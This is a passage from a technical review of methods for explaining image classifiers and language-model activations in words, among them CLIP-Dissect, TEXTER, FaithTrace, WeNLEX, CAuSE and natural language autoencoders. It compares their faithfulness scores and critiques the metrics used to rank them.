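MILAN does poorly when researchers test its descriptions on a neuron's whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) had already reported in *CLIP-Dissect* that MILAN's descriptions were sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong. Their method uses CLIP to match a neuron's activations to a list of concepts.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the main methods by correlation. For the automatic scores, the image-text model SigLIP judged whether each concept was present in a picture. People then made the same judgement for the five best methods that give one simple description per neuron. Two people rated each of 90 pictures per description, for 100 neurons in each network. The table shows four of these five methods and MILAN, which scored too low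 for the human study.

| Method | ResNet-50, automatic | Vision transformer, automatic | ResNet-50, people | Vision transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | – | – |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.151 |

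MILAN's result for the vision transformer is partly unfair. The method needs to know where in a picture a neuron is active, but these neurons produce only one number per picture, so the researchers had to use that number for every location in the picture.

Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA both use large language models, and MAIA can also generate and edit pictures to test possible descriptions. Neither did better overall than CLIP-Dissect. The researchers suggest that these methods rely too much on the most activating pictures and that the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. Linear Explanations, the most successful method, fits its concepts to the full range of activations. The version in the table also uses SigLIP to choose its concepts, which probably helps it in the automatic test, but it also came first with human raters.

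Even the best scores are low. A correlation of 0.18 means that the description accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation, though rating errors may have lowered the figure. The scores are low partly because one concept is often not enough to describe a neuron. Linear Explanations can also describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In a version that uses dataset labels, allowing an average of 4.4 concepts per neuron raised the automatic score for ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.29. Longer descriptions are more accurate but harder to understand.

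*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a neuron's description by trial and error. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The language model uses the scores to propose a better concept, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, an early candidate was "pool table", but "weightlifting" produced a stronger response. On average, 25% of the final labels were not in the initial list of concepts.

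LINE outperformed CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and one other method on a benchmark that also uses generated pictures. That benchmark favours LINE, and both of its measures failed the tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured correlation on real pictures, where LINE's average was about twice CLIP-Dissect's but only slightly above Describe-and-Dissect's. LINE's developers acknowledge that it may find only one of a neuron's meanings because it looks for the highest activation.

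The researchers also tested some labels by editing photographs. When they removed the volcano from one picture and the steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero. In other cases the editing program failed to remove the object or left visible traces, which made the results hard to interpret. The successful edits are good evidence that the neurons respond to volcanoes and steam trains, but the researchers did not measure the effect on the classifier's label.

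## Keeping only text that influences the decision

A description can be true of a neuron or a whole feature vector and still have little to do with the label the classifier chose. Some researchers therefore accept a phrase as an explanation only if it names something that influenced the decision. They also avoid training on human-written sentences because they suspect such training makes explanations unfaithful.

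### The case against learning from annotators

In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) argue that an explainer trained on annotated text reflects what the annotators wanted, not how the classifier reached its decision. They apply this criticism both to systems trained on written reasons and to DeViL, which was trained on captions.

Their own results contain good evidence against one of the trained systems, NLX-GPT, which predicts a label and writes the reason for it in a single stream of text. They used CLIP to measure how well its sentences fit the pictures. The score was 28.53 for all nine classifiers, presumably because NLX-GPT wrote the same sentences each time. It explains its own label, so replacing a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer doesn't change its text. The criticism applies less to DeViL, whose text does change with the classifier's features.

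Sammani and Deligiannis call their alternative zero-shot, meaning it needs no example explanations. Like the other zero-shot methods, it still needs some training.

### Mapping features to CLIP

CLIP can compare a picture with a phrase, but an ordinary classifier cannot. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect the two with a linear map:

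*h*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b*

Here *z* is the classifier's feature vector, *W* is a table of learned weights and *b* is a list of learned constants. To train the map, the researchers run ImageNet pictures through both the classifier and CLIP's image encoder. They adjust *W* and *b* to minimize the average squared distance between *h*(*z*) and CLIP's vector for the same picture. The training needs no labels or captions. Afterwards, anyone can compare *h*(*z*) with CLIP's vector for any phrase.

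The map is linear because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features. A linear map can only stretch, mix and shift them, so it can add little information. With this map, vision transformers trained without labels could sort ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of the classifiers recognised colours better than CLIP did. The classifiers were barely better than chance at recognising digits, perhaps because digits matter little for ImageNet labels. The map was also trained only on ImageNet pictures, which could explain some of the errors.

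Moayeri and colleagues also tried the reverse, mapping CLIP's phrase vectors into the classifier's space. This worked less well, possibly because CLIP's vectors have fewer entries than most classifiers' feature vectors.

Text-To-Concept explains a picture by returning the phrases closest to *h*(*z*), whether or not the things they describe affected the label. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* cites a cat picture for which Text-To-Concept returned "cushions". For another picture, labeled "person", the top phrases were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel". The comparison does not use the label, so with a fixed list of phrases, the method would return the same ones for any label.

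Sammani and colleagues add that the map makes people interpret a classifier through CLIP's measure of similarity. For example, written words in a picture easily skew CLIP's output, and this bias could carry over into explanations of a classifier that lacks it.

A new classifier, called a concept bottleneck model, can tie phrases firmly to the label by first scoring a list of concepts and then computing the label from those scores. Moayeri and colleagues built one with 28 attributes and a ResNet-50 that reached 93.8% accuracy on a small dataset. Each attribute contributes exactly its score times its weight to a logit. These contributions explain the new classifier, but the original may have reached the same label in another way.

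### Predicting the classifier's weights from words

Sammani and Deligiannis found a way to map text to the classifier without using CLIP. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, with one weight per feature. Each list therefore belongs to the same space as the features, and each is paired with a class name. An ImageNet classifier supplies 1,000 such pairs.

Researchers turn a text such as "an image of a tench" into a vector with a text encoder that was never trained on pictures. A small network learns to convert this vector into the classifier's weights for "tench". Its loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted weights and the real ones. Training takes about ten seconds and uses no pictures. The network can then convert any other phrase into a vector that they can compare with the features.

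The map is rough because it is trained on only a thousand examples. In one test, the researchers trained it on 900 class names and predicted the weights for the other 100. A ResNet-50 using the predicted weights recognised pictures of these 100 classes 33.3% of the time when choosing among all 1,000, compared with 0.2% for an untrained map. For one vision transformer, however, accuracy was only 9.2%. Explanations require the map to generalise further, because a phrase such as "a bright red glow" is less like the training examples than a new class name is.

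The system writes sentences with GPT-2, a small language model that stays frozen. For each next word, it converts 512 possible continuations into the classifier's space and compares them with the picture's features. It then adjusts a few learned vectors that steer GPT-2 towards the closer matches. Twenty rounds produce 20 sentences, and one explanation takes about 35 seconds.

The last step undermines the purpose of the method because it chooses among the 20 sentences by CLIP-Score, which measures how well text fits a picture and does not depend on the classifier. CLIP-Score is also one of the measures that Sammani and Deligiannis use to compare methods, which gives their system an advantage because it submits the highest-scoring of 20 sentences. For ResNet-50, their sentences scored 30.56, and those of four trained explainers scored between 28.38 and 28.53.

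For another measure, which does involve the classifier, they generated a picture from each explanation and compared its features with those of the original picture. Their method scored 0.708 for ResNet-50, within the trained explainers' range of 0.703 to 0.710. For DINOv2, a vision transformer, it scored 0.314, below the lowest trained explainer's 0.354.

The explanations can still suggest useful hypotheses. When a ResNet-50 labelled a leatherback turtle "volcano", the explanation mentioned a bright red glow, and the researchers concluded that the classifier was sensitive to shifts in colour. Recolouring the photograph would test this. In another case, a pill bottle among glass jars produced text about caffeine and garlic powder. The search matches a sentence with the whole feature vector, so the background can skew the result, much as it can with Text-To-Concept.

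### Finding the neurons behind a label

TEXTER, a method from December 2025, first finds the neurons that contributed most to the label, then describes only what those neurons respond to. It finds these neurons with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly, so it can be misleading if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, which wrongly suggests that *x* had no effect, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

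Integrated gradients average the gradient along a straight line from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the actual input:

contribution of *z*ⱼ = (*z*ⱼ − baseline value of *z*ⱼ) × average gradient along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The contribution of *x* is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and at the baseline.

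TEXTER applies this to the classifier's features, using a baseline where every feature is zero. If the last layer is linear, as in ResNet-50, the gradient of a class's logit is constant along the line, so each contribution is the feature times its weight. Biran and McKeown used the same product to justify a linear classifier's predictions.

TEXTER keeps the six neurons with the highest contributions. It then repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to make these neurons more active, while a constraint preserves the mix of coarse and fine detail found in natural images. TEXTER passes the resulting "concept image" through the classifier and the linear map from Text-To-Concept, then returns the phrases that best match the result. For the cat, this gave "whisker spots" instead of "cushions".

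TEXTER chooses neurons according to the class, so it can explain different labels for one picture. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, the phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae" and "slender body segments". The researchers inferred that the classifier had mistaken twigs in the background for limbs. That is a reasonable guess, but the photograph affects the concept image only through the choice of neurons, so "slender antennae" may describe what these neurons usually respond to rather than anything in this photograph.

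### Sparse autoencoders

Selecting six neurons worked for convolutional networks but failed for vision transformers, apparently because transformers spread the evidence for an object over many neurons. TEXTER therefore adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Each entry is meant to have a clearer meaning than a neuron does.

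The autoencoder computes the list *a* from the features *z*, keeps only the largest entries and tries to rebuild *z*:

*a* = TopK(*W*_enc(*z* − *b*_pre))

loss = ‖*z* − *W*_dec *a*‖²

*W*_enc, *b*_pre and *W*_dec are learned, and TopK sets all but the *K* largest entries to zero. In TEXTER, the list is eight times as long as the feature vector and keeps 10% of its entries. ResNet-50's 2,048 features become a list of 16,384 entries, of which about 1,638 can be non-zero. The list is sparse, but it still uses about 80% as many numbers as the original vector. TEXTER then calculates contributions for these entries and draws a concept image for the top six.

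To check the concept images, the researchers took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how often the classifier gave the concept image the same label as the original.

| Classifier | Same label, without autoencoder | Same label, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DINO vision transformer | 0.08 | 0.89 |

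The two DINO models learned their features without labels. The autoencoder greatly improved the concept images for the transformers but made them worse for all three convolutional networks.

This test shows only that the selected entries carry evidence for the class. TEXTER chose them because they raised the class's logit, so an image designed to activate them should get the same label. A typical picture of the class would also pass, even if it showed none of the details that mattered in the original photograph. The vision transformer assigned slightly higher confidence to the concept images than to the photographs, but the cosine similarity between their full sets of logits was only 0.44.

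The evidence for the phrases themselves is weaker. TEXTER's phrases matched the concept images better than Text-To-Concept's did, but TEXTER had produced those images. Text-To-Concept's phrases matched the original ImageNet pictures better.

A more relevant test used another network to find the region each phrase referred to, then gradually deleted these regions and tracked the score for the label. A lower average score during deletion is better. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.280 with TEXTER's phrases, 0.308 with Text-To-Concept's and 0.300 with phrases chosen at random from the same list. TEXTER had a small advantage, and Text-To-Concept did no better than the random phrases. The test cannot distinguish between phrases such as "cat body" and "striped pattern", which refer to nearly the same pixels.

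### Measuring a phrase's effect on the logit

FaithTrace, which Yamauchi and colleagues presented in May 2026, calculates whether moving the features towards a phrase would raise the logit of the predicted class. It doesn't use the concept image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used the same kind of calculation, but it got the direction for each concept from example pictures, whereas FaithTrace gets it from text.

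It starts with the similarity between the picture and a phrase *t* in CLIP's space:

*s* = *ĥ* · *t̂*

The vectors *ĥ* and *t̂* are the mapped features *h*(*z*) and CLIP's vector for the phrase, both scaled to length 1. The next step is to find the change in *z* that would increase *s* fastest, which is the gradient of *s*. Since *s* is *h*(*z*) · *t̂* divided by the length of *h*(*z*), the quotient rule and the chain rule give

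*v* = *W*ᵀ(*t̂* − *s* *ĥ*) / ‖*h*(*z*)‖

The expression in brackets is the part of the phrase's vector that does not lie along the picture's vector. *W*ᵀ, the linear map's weight table with rows and columns swapped, maps this part back into the classifier's feature space. FaithTrace then scales *v* to length 1, giving *v̂*, so that every phrase gets a step of the same size.

Moving the features a small distance ε along *v̂* changes the logit *g* of the predicted class by

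*g*(*z* + ε*v̂*) − *g*(*z*) ≈ ε ∇*g* · *v̂*

where ∇*g* is the gradient of the logit with respect to the features. The product ∇*g* · *v̂* is called the directional derivative, and FaithTrace uses it as the phrase's influence score. For a linear last layer, ∇*g* is just the list of weights for the class, and the formula is exact for a step of any size.

Suppose a classifier has only two features and has labelled a picture "brambling". The gradient of the logit is (2, −1), so the logit rises with the first feature and falls with the second. Three phrases give these directions:

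| Phrase | Direction | Calculation | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange plumage | (0.8, −0.6) | 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) | 2.2 |
| small bird | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| birdseed | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 | −1 |

A step of 0.01 towards "orange plumage" would raise the logit by 0.022, while the same step towards "birdseed" would lower it by 0.01. FaithTrace would return "orange plumage", even if CLIP scored "birdseed" as a better match for the picture. For the real brambling photograph discussed earlier, it returned "orange mottled plumage".

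FaithTrace can also suggest why a classifier made a mistake. When one classifier labelled a jay "little blue heron", Text-To-Concept returned "bird in motion", which had a slightly negative score. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", which appears in most training pictures of little blue herons. A good next step would be to replace the background and check whether the label changes.

### What the low error rate means

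Yamauchi and colleagues counted how often the top phrase had a negative score across 1,000 pictures, meaning that a step towards the phrase would lower the logit it was supposed to explain.

| Method of choosing the phrase | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | DINO vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.5% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Text-To-Concept | 39.0% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 25.4% | 27.4% | 62.5% |
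| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace's lead is less impressive than it looks because the test uses the same score FaithTrace uses to choose its phrases. FaithTrace picks the highest-scoring of 130 phrases, so its top phrase can have a negative score only if all 130 do. The 3.6% is therefore the share of pictures for which no phrase on the list had a positive score. It does not show how often FaithTrace found the real reason for a label.

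If the directions are right, about two in five of Text-To-Concept's top phrases for ResNet-50 counted against the label, so how well a phrase matches the picture is a poor guide to its influence on the decision.

The results for randomly chosen phrases give some reason to doubt FaithTrace's directions, though. Every phrase on the list is supposed to suit the predicted class, yet 85.5% of those chosen at random lowered ResNet-50's logit. The directions may share a component that lowers the logit whatever the phrase means. If so, some of the apparent errors by Text-To-Concept and TEXTER would come from how FaithTrace turns phrases into directions.

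A second test used larger steps, from 1% to 32% of the feature vector's length. It measured confidence based on the gap between the logits of the predicted class and its closest rival. This is sensible because a phrase that raises the predicted class's logit might raise a rival's even more. FaithTrace again did best, but the effects were small for ResNet-50. Moving the features away from FaithTrace's top three phrases lowered confidence by an average of only 0.8 percentage points per step. The average was 2.9 points for misclassified pictures, where the classifier was presumably less certain already. Much of the evidence for a label may therefore lie outside the chosen phrases. Researchers could examine this by trying to rebuild the features from the text.

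This test uses the same directions as the first, so it still depends on the linear map. Every direction is a combination of the rows of *W*, and there are fewer rows than ResNet-50 has features, so the directions cannot cover the whole feature space. If the classifier relies on a pattern outside the part they cover, no phrase can get credit for describing it.

The map can also fail to separate things that occur together. For a photograph of a goldfish, FaithTrace returned "glass aquarium", which Yamauchi and colleagues say drove the prediction. But pictures of aquariums usually contain fish, so the direction for "glass aquarium" may include some of what the classifier uses to recognise fish. Removing the aquarium from the photograph would help separate its effect from the fish's.

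*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports that a widely used way of learning concept directions from example pictures can produce arbitrary sensitivity scores. In a controlled experiment with artificial birds, noise in the direction for "wing" made the concept's overall score negative when it should have been positive.

FaithTrace also doesn't check whether the phrase is true of the picture, so it can return an attribute that isn't visible but would matter if it were. Suppose the first feature in the brambling example responds to orange plumage and is zero because leaves hide the bird's breast. Integrated gradients would give this feature a contribution of 2 × 0 = 0. "Orange plumage" could still score 2.2, because the score measures what would happen if the features moved in the phrase's direction. The phrase critic could make a different error, approving an attribute that was visible but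 that the network didn't use.

### Who writes the candidate phrases

TEXTER and FaithTrace can only return phrases from their concept bank, a list of candidates that other models write for each prediction. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo writes 100 phrases from the predicted class alone. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL writes 30 more from the predicted class and the picture. Both models are instructed to write phrases of one to three words about the object and its surroundings, without naming the class.

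These models are given the label before they write, so nearly every phrase in the bank will sound like a plausible reason for it. The method can then identify which expected association scores highest, but it can't find an unexpected one. If a classifier recognised herons by a photographer's watermark, the bank would probably not mention watermarks. Some phrases describe things no photograph could show, such as the "distinctive ribbit sound" that Text-To-Concept selected for a bullfrog.

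Phrases that nearly name the class are another problem. For a trilobite, FaithTrace returned "arthropod fossil" with a very high score. A trilobite is a fossil arthropod, so the phrase almost defines the label. The high score is therefore unsurprising and reveals little about which visual details the classifier used.

A general word list, such as the common English words that Sammani and colleagues use, does not reveal the answer to the writer. When they turned a vision transformer into a concept bottleneck model, it was 79.3% accurate with a general list and 76.4% with concepts written by a language model. The general list preserved more of the information needed for the label, but its explanations were not necessarily more faithful.

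General words also introduce errors. For the bird called a drake, the method returned "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associated the name with the musician Drake. Sammani and colleagues report that such mistakes contribute only about 0.01% of the logit.

Setting concepts to zero also tests whether they influence the decision. For pictures from ten ImageNet classes, doing this to the five concepts most relevant to the class reduced the accuracy of a converted ResNet-50 from 96.8% to 76.0%. This is direct evidence of influence, but again only in the converted classifier, where the concepts are part of the calculation by design.

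### What still needs training

The classifier stays frozen in all four methods, but each trains something to connect it with language.

| Method | What it trains | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Text-To-Concept | linear map from features to CLIP | ImageNet pictures |
| Sammani and Deligiannis | small network from text to class weights; steering vectors for each explanation | 1,000 class names and their weights; the picture to explain |
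| TEXTER | linear map; sparse autoencoder | 20% of ImageNet's training pictures for the map; the classifier's training pictures for the autoencoder |
| FaithTrace | linear map | 20% of ImageNet's training pictures |

None of this material includes explanations or captions, so these methods train the explainer without annotators. But people's habits of description still affect which phrases are available and which pictures those phrases seem to fit, because CLIP learned from pictures and text on the internet, and the language models that fill the concept banks learned from human writing.

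## Testing a description by rebuilding what it describes

TEXTER and FaithTrace return a few phrases from a list, and neither is penalized when those phrases leave out most of what the classifier's features contain. A stricter test gives the text alone to another network, the reconstructor, and measures how much of the features or the decision it can recover. On the fourth view, a description is good if the reconstructor succeeds.

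This view is attractive mainly because it provides a training signal. The feature vector is available for every picture, so a reconstructor's attempt to rebuild it can be scored automatically. An explainer can't learn by imitating correct explanations, because nobody knows the true explanation of a feature vector.

Earlier systems used parts of this idea. The 2016 bird explainer, for example, was rewarded for sentences that identified the species. But these systems did not train the explainer to write text from which the classifier's features could be recovered.

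### From an X-ray to a sentence and back

*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) made rebuilding part of the training. The target network is a classifier that marks each of ten findings in a chest X-ray as positive, uncertain or negative. Seven are diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and the other three, such as lung opacity, count as evidence for a diagnosis.

WeNLEX writes one sentence for each diagnosis that the classifier marks as positive or uncertain. Its explainer takes the classifier's features and ten predictions, along with the name of the diagnosis, and produces a sentence vector of 768 numbers that a text decoder can turn into words. During training, a small image generator turns the same vector into a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, which the classifier processes as if it were an X-ray.

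The first loss compares the features of the generated pictures with those of the original:

reconstruction loss = ‖*f*(*x*) − (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x̂*ᵢ)‖

Here *x* is the original X-ray, *x̂*ᵢ is the picture made from the *i*-th explanation, *n* is the number of explanations, and *f* computes the classifier's features. The formula averages over the explanations because the original features reflect all the diagnoses at once.

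Errors can cancel out in an average, so a second loss applies to each picture separately. The classifier must give the picture the same diagnosis it gave the original X-ray, even if that diagnosis was wrong. This allows WeNLEX to train on the classifier's mistakes, for which no radiologist has written an explanation.

Neither loss makes the text sound like a doctor's. For that, the researchers collected five clinician-written explanations for each diagnosis, 35 in all, and used a third loss called maximum mean discrepancy:

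MMD² = average *k*(generated, generated) + average *k*(clinician, clinician) − 2 × average *k*(generated, clinician)

The function *k* measures the similarity of two sentence vectors, from 1 for identical vectors towards 0 for distant ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 among generated sentences, 0.6 among clinicians' sentences, and 0.5 between the two groups. The loss is 0.9 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. It falls if the generated sentences become more varied or more like the clinicians'. A generated sentence doesn't have to match any particular sentence written by a clinician.

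WeNLEX learned from much more human writing than the 35 explanations. Its text encoder and decoder had already trained on medical abstracts and on sentences from a large collection of radiology reports, which exposed them to the way radiologists write. WeNLEX still used far fewer explanations than the fully supervised system that Rio-Torto and colleagues compared it with, which trained on 35,600 explanations extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. Using 10 or 20 explanations per diagnosis instead of five brought no clear improvement.

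### Results for chest X-rays

The researchers measured faithfulness in two ways. First, a labelling program identified the evidence mentioned in each explanation and compared it with the evidence the classifier had predicted, giving a score out of 100. Second, the medical vision-language model CheXagent located the region that an explanation described, and the researchers covered that region to see whether the classifier's decision changed. They also tested whether CheXagent could identify the diagnosis from the explanation alone, and measured how much explanations of the same diagnosis overlapped in wording.

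| Training | Evidence score | Decision changed | Diagnosis identified from text | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | 10.4 | 97.6% | 90.0% | 8.8 |
| 35 explanations, no rebuilding | 7.6 | 92.0% | 86.9% | 10.4 |
| Rebuilding the features | 9.3 | 92.5% | 77.8% | 2.7 |
| Rebuilding the features and diagnosis | 9.4 | 91.5% | 90.5% | 4.0 |

The fall in overlap is the clearest effect of rebuilding. Without rebuilding, WeNLEX could write much the same sentence for every case of pneumonia, like the bird model that knew only the species. It is less clear that rebuilding made the descriptions more faithful. The evidence score rose from 7.6 to 9.3, but its standard deviation was about 1.2 across three training runs of the complete system. Covering the described region changed the decision over 90% of the time with or without rebuilding, but this figure is hard to interpret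 without knowing how often covering a random region would do the same.

When WeNLEX explained a frozen classifier, it did worse than the fully supervised system on both tests of faithfulness, although Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that fully supervised explanations are plausible but unfaithful. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had trained the supervised system's classifier together with its explainer. When they trained WeNLEX's classifier the same way, its evidence score rose to 10.6, slightly above the supervised system's. The classifier also became slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 67.3 compared with 65.1 for the frozen one, where 50 is chance. But joint training changes the classifier, so a hospital can't use it to explain a classifier it already has.

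None of the scores measures how closely the rebuilt features match the original ones. Even a close match would be only indirect evidence about the text, because the image generator receives the 768 numbers, not the words. Information could pass from the explainer to the picture without appearing in the sentence a doctor reads. The picture also doesn't have to look like an X-ray, as long as the classifier computes the right features from it.

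A version for patients illustrates the danger. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the 35 explanations in everyday language and trained WeNLEX on the result. The reading level fell from college to tenth grade, but CheXagent could identify the diagnosis from only 64% of the explanations. The researchers suggest that CheXagent was unfamiliar with lay wording. But in one of their examples, "atelectasis or scarring" had become "barely visible", which would not tell a patient the diagnosis.

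### Recovering a decision through GPT-2

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a classifier's decision instead of a picture's features. The classifiers are multimodal, meaning they take an image and a text together. One decides whether a meme is offensive. Another decides whether a sentence follows from a photograph, contradicts it or does neither.

The classifier's encoder combines the image and text into one vector, the hidden state, and a classification head computes the label from that vector. CAuSE freezes the encoder and the head. A small network converts the hidden state into the first input of GPT-2, which then writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". Another network, the aggregator, turns GPT-2's output into a vector the same size as the hidden state and passes it to a copy of the classification head.

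Training combines four losses. The first is the usual caption loss on example explanations. The second trains the copied head to give the same class probabilities as the original. The third compares the two heads after an intervention, and the fourth encourages their weights to stay similar.

The intervention needs two inputs, A and B. The researchers run A through the original head and record the values of a random fifth of its neurons. They then run B, but overwrite those neurons with the values recorded for A, which produces a new set of class probabilities. They do the same with the corresponding neurons in the copied head. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two results:

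KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

In the paper's example, the original head gives probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 after the intervention, and the copy gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The three terms of the divergence are 0.247, −0.076 and −0.088, which add up to about 0.083. The paper prints 0.0361, apparently because it uses base-10 instead of natural logarithms. The divergence would be zero if the copy's probabilities matched the original's.

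Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that if the two heads are identical and respond the same way to such interventions, the aggregator must be returning the original hidden state. CAuSE would then be rebuilding the classifier's internal state through a language model. They prove this only for an idealised case with two neurons.

For each position in the sentence, GPT-2 computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary of about 50,000. The aggregator adds up these scores over the whole sentence and works from the totals. As in WeNLEX, the rebuilding therefore does not start from the words that people read. The totals can carry far more information than those words, so a successful reconstruction does not establish that the sentence is enough to recover the decision.

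CAuSE also relies much more on written explanations than WeNLEX does. Two of its datasets contain human explanations: VQA-X, which Park and colleagues collected, and e-SNLI-VE, the dataset of photographs and sentences. The researchers used 5,997 training examples from VQA-X and 9,000 from e-SNLI-VE. They also used 6,997 memes, with explanations written by GPT-4o for the offensive ones. People edited about half of the explanations in the test set. CAuSE trains on an explanation only when the classifier's label was correct. When the label was wrong, CAuSE learns to match it but has no example explanation to learn from.

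### What CAuSE's faithfulness score measures

To measure faithfulness, the researchers look for a small change to the hidden state that makes the classifier switch to another class. They give the changed hidden state to the explainer and check whether the class named in its text switches to the same one. Because the text sometimes names no class, the final score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the agreement on the new class and the share of texts that name any class. The score is low if either percentage is low.

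The table compares CAuSE with versions trained on fewer losses, for two of the four classifiers in the study.

| Dataset and classifier | Caption loss only | Caption loss and matching labels | All four losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes, VisualBERT | 38.9 | 40.7 | 51.5 |
| Memes, Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| e-SNLI-VE, VisualBERT | 59.2 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE, Qwen-VL | 77.9 | 69.6 | 80.8 |
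| VQA-X, VisualBERT | 11.4 | 9.9 | 40.2 |
| VQA-X, Qwen-VL | 18.3 | 8.3 | 28.7 |

The full version had the highest score in 10 of 12 comparisons across the four classifiers. Interventions during training therefore seem to help the explainer follow the classifier when the classifier's hidden state changes. However, they also make the explainer's text less like a person's. For VisualBERT on VQA-X, BLEU-4 fell from 0.41 to 0.19.

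The researchers also trained general vision-language models to imitate the classifiers' labels and explain them. The best of these scored 72.4 for agreement with the classifier on memes, while CAuSE scored about 99 for three of its four classifiers. On VQA-X, a trained LLaVA did better than CAuSE, scoring 94.1 against CAuSE's 61.2 to 87.8.

All of these scores concern the label, which is the easy part of the explanation. For an antisemitic meme, CAuSE correctly reproduced the classifier's label, "offensive", but its stated reason was that the meme promoted negative stereotypes about Muslims. This counts as complete agreement because the labels match. In another case, the classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm, and CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues infer that the classifier may have relied on the lack of colour.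 This is a good hypothesis, and showing the classifier a colour version would test it.

One of their tests does examine the reasons. They used LIME, a method that estimates which words and image regions influenced a label, and asked a multimodal language model to rank three explanations by how well they matched LIME's results. Scores average 1 by design. CAuSE scored 1.08 on memes, 1.15 on e-SNLI-VE and 1.01 on VQA-X, ahead of both simpler versions each time. These leads are modest and depend on both LIME's estimates and the language model's rankings being accurate.

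### Rebuilding an activation from words alone

WeNLEX had to convert its sentences into pictures because an image classifier can't read or write. Language models can, so one copy of a model can learn to describe the model's activations, and another copy can learn to rebuild those activations directly from the description.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Claude, the family of language models developed by their company, Anthropic. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the vector for one token at one layer. In most of the Claude experiments, this layer was two thirds of the way through the model.

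The first half of an NLA, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the vector for one of the prompt's tokens. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its vector for the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

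The reconstructor receives only the text, so anything that helps it must be in the words that people read, though perhaps not in a form they would understand. This makes it a much better test of the text than those in WeNLEX and CAuSE.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that a description can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. This design therefore defines a good description as one from which the activation can be accurately reconstructed.

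### The warm start

A copy of the target model writes nonsense when first used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which both the verbalizer and the network that rebuilds activations from its descriptions learn to imitate examples.

The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and lists the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. One passage about Korean history stops mid-name, at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty must be completed first.

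The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude's guesses take the place of explanations written by people. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking Claude to imagine a model's internal processing, and that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries keep their format, short paragraphs with bold headings, through the rest of the training.

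### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

After the warm start, the summaries are no longer needed. Both halves now train to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction:

*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

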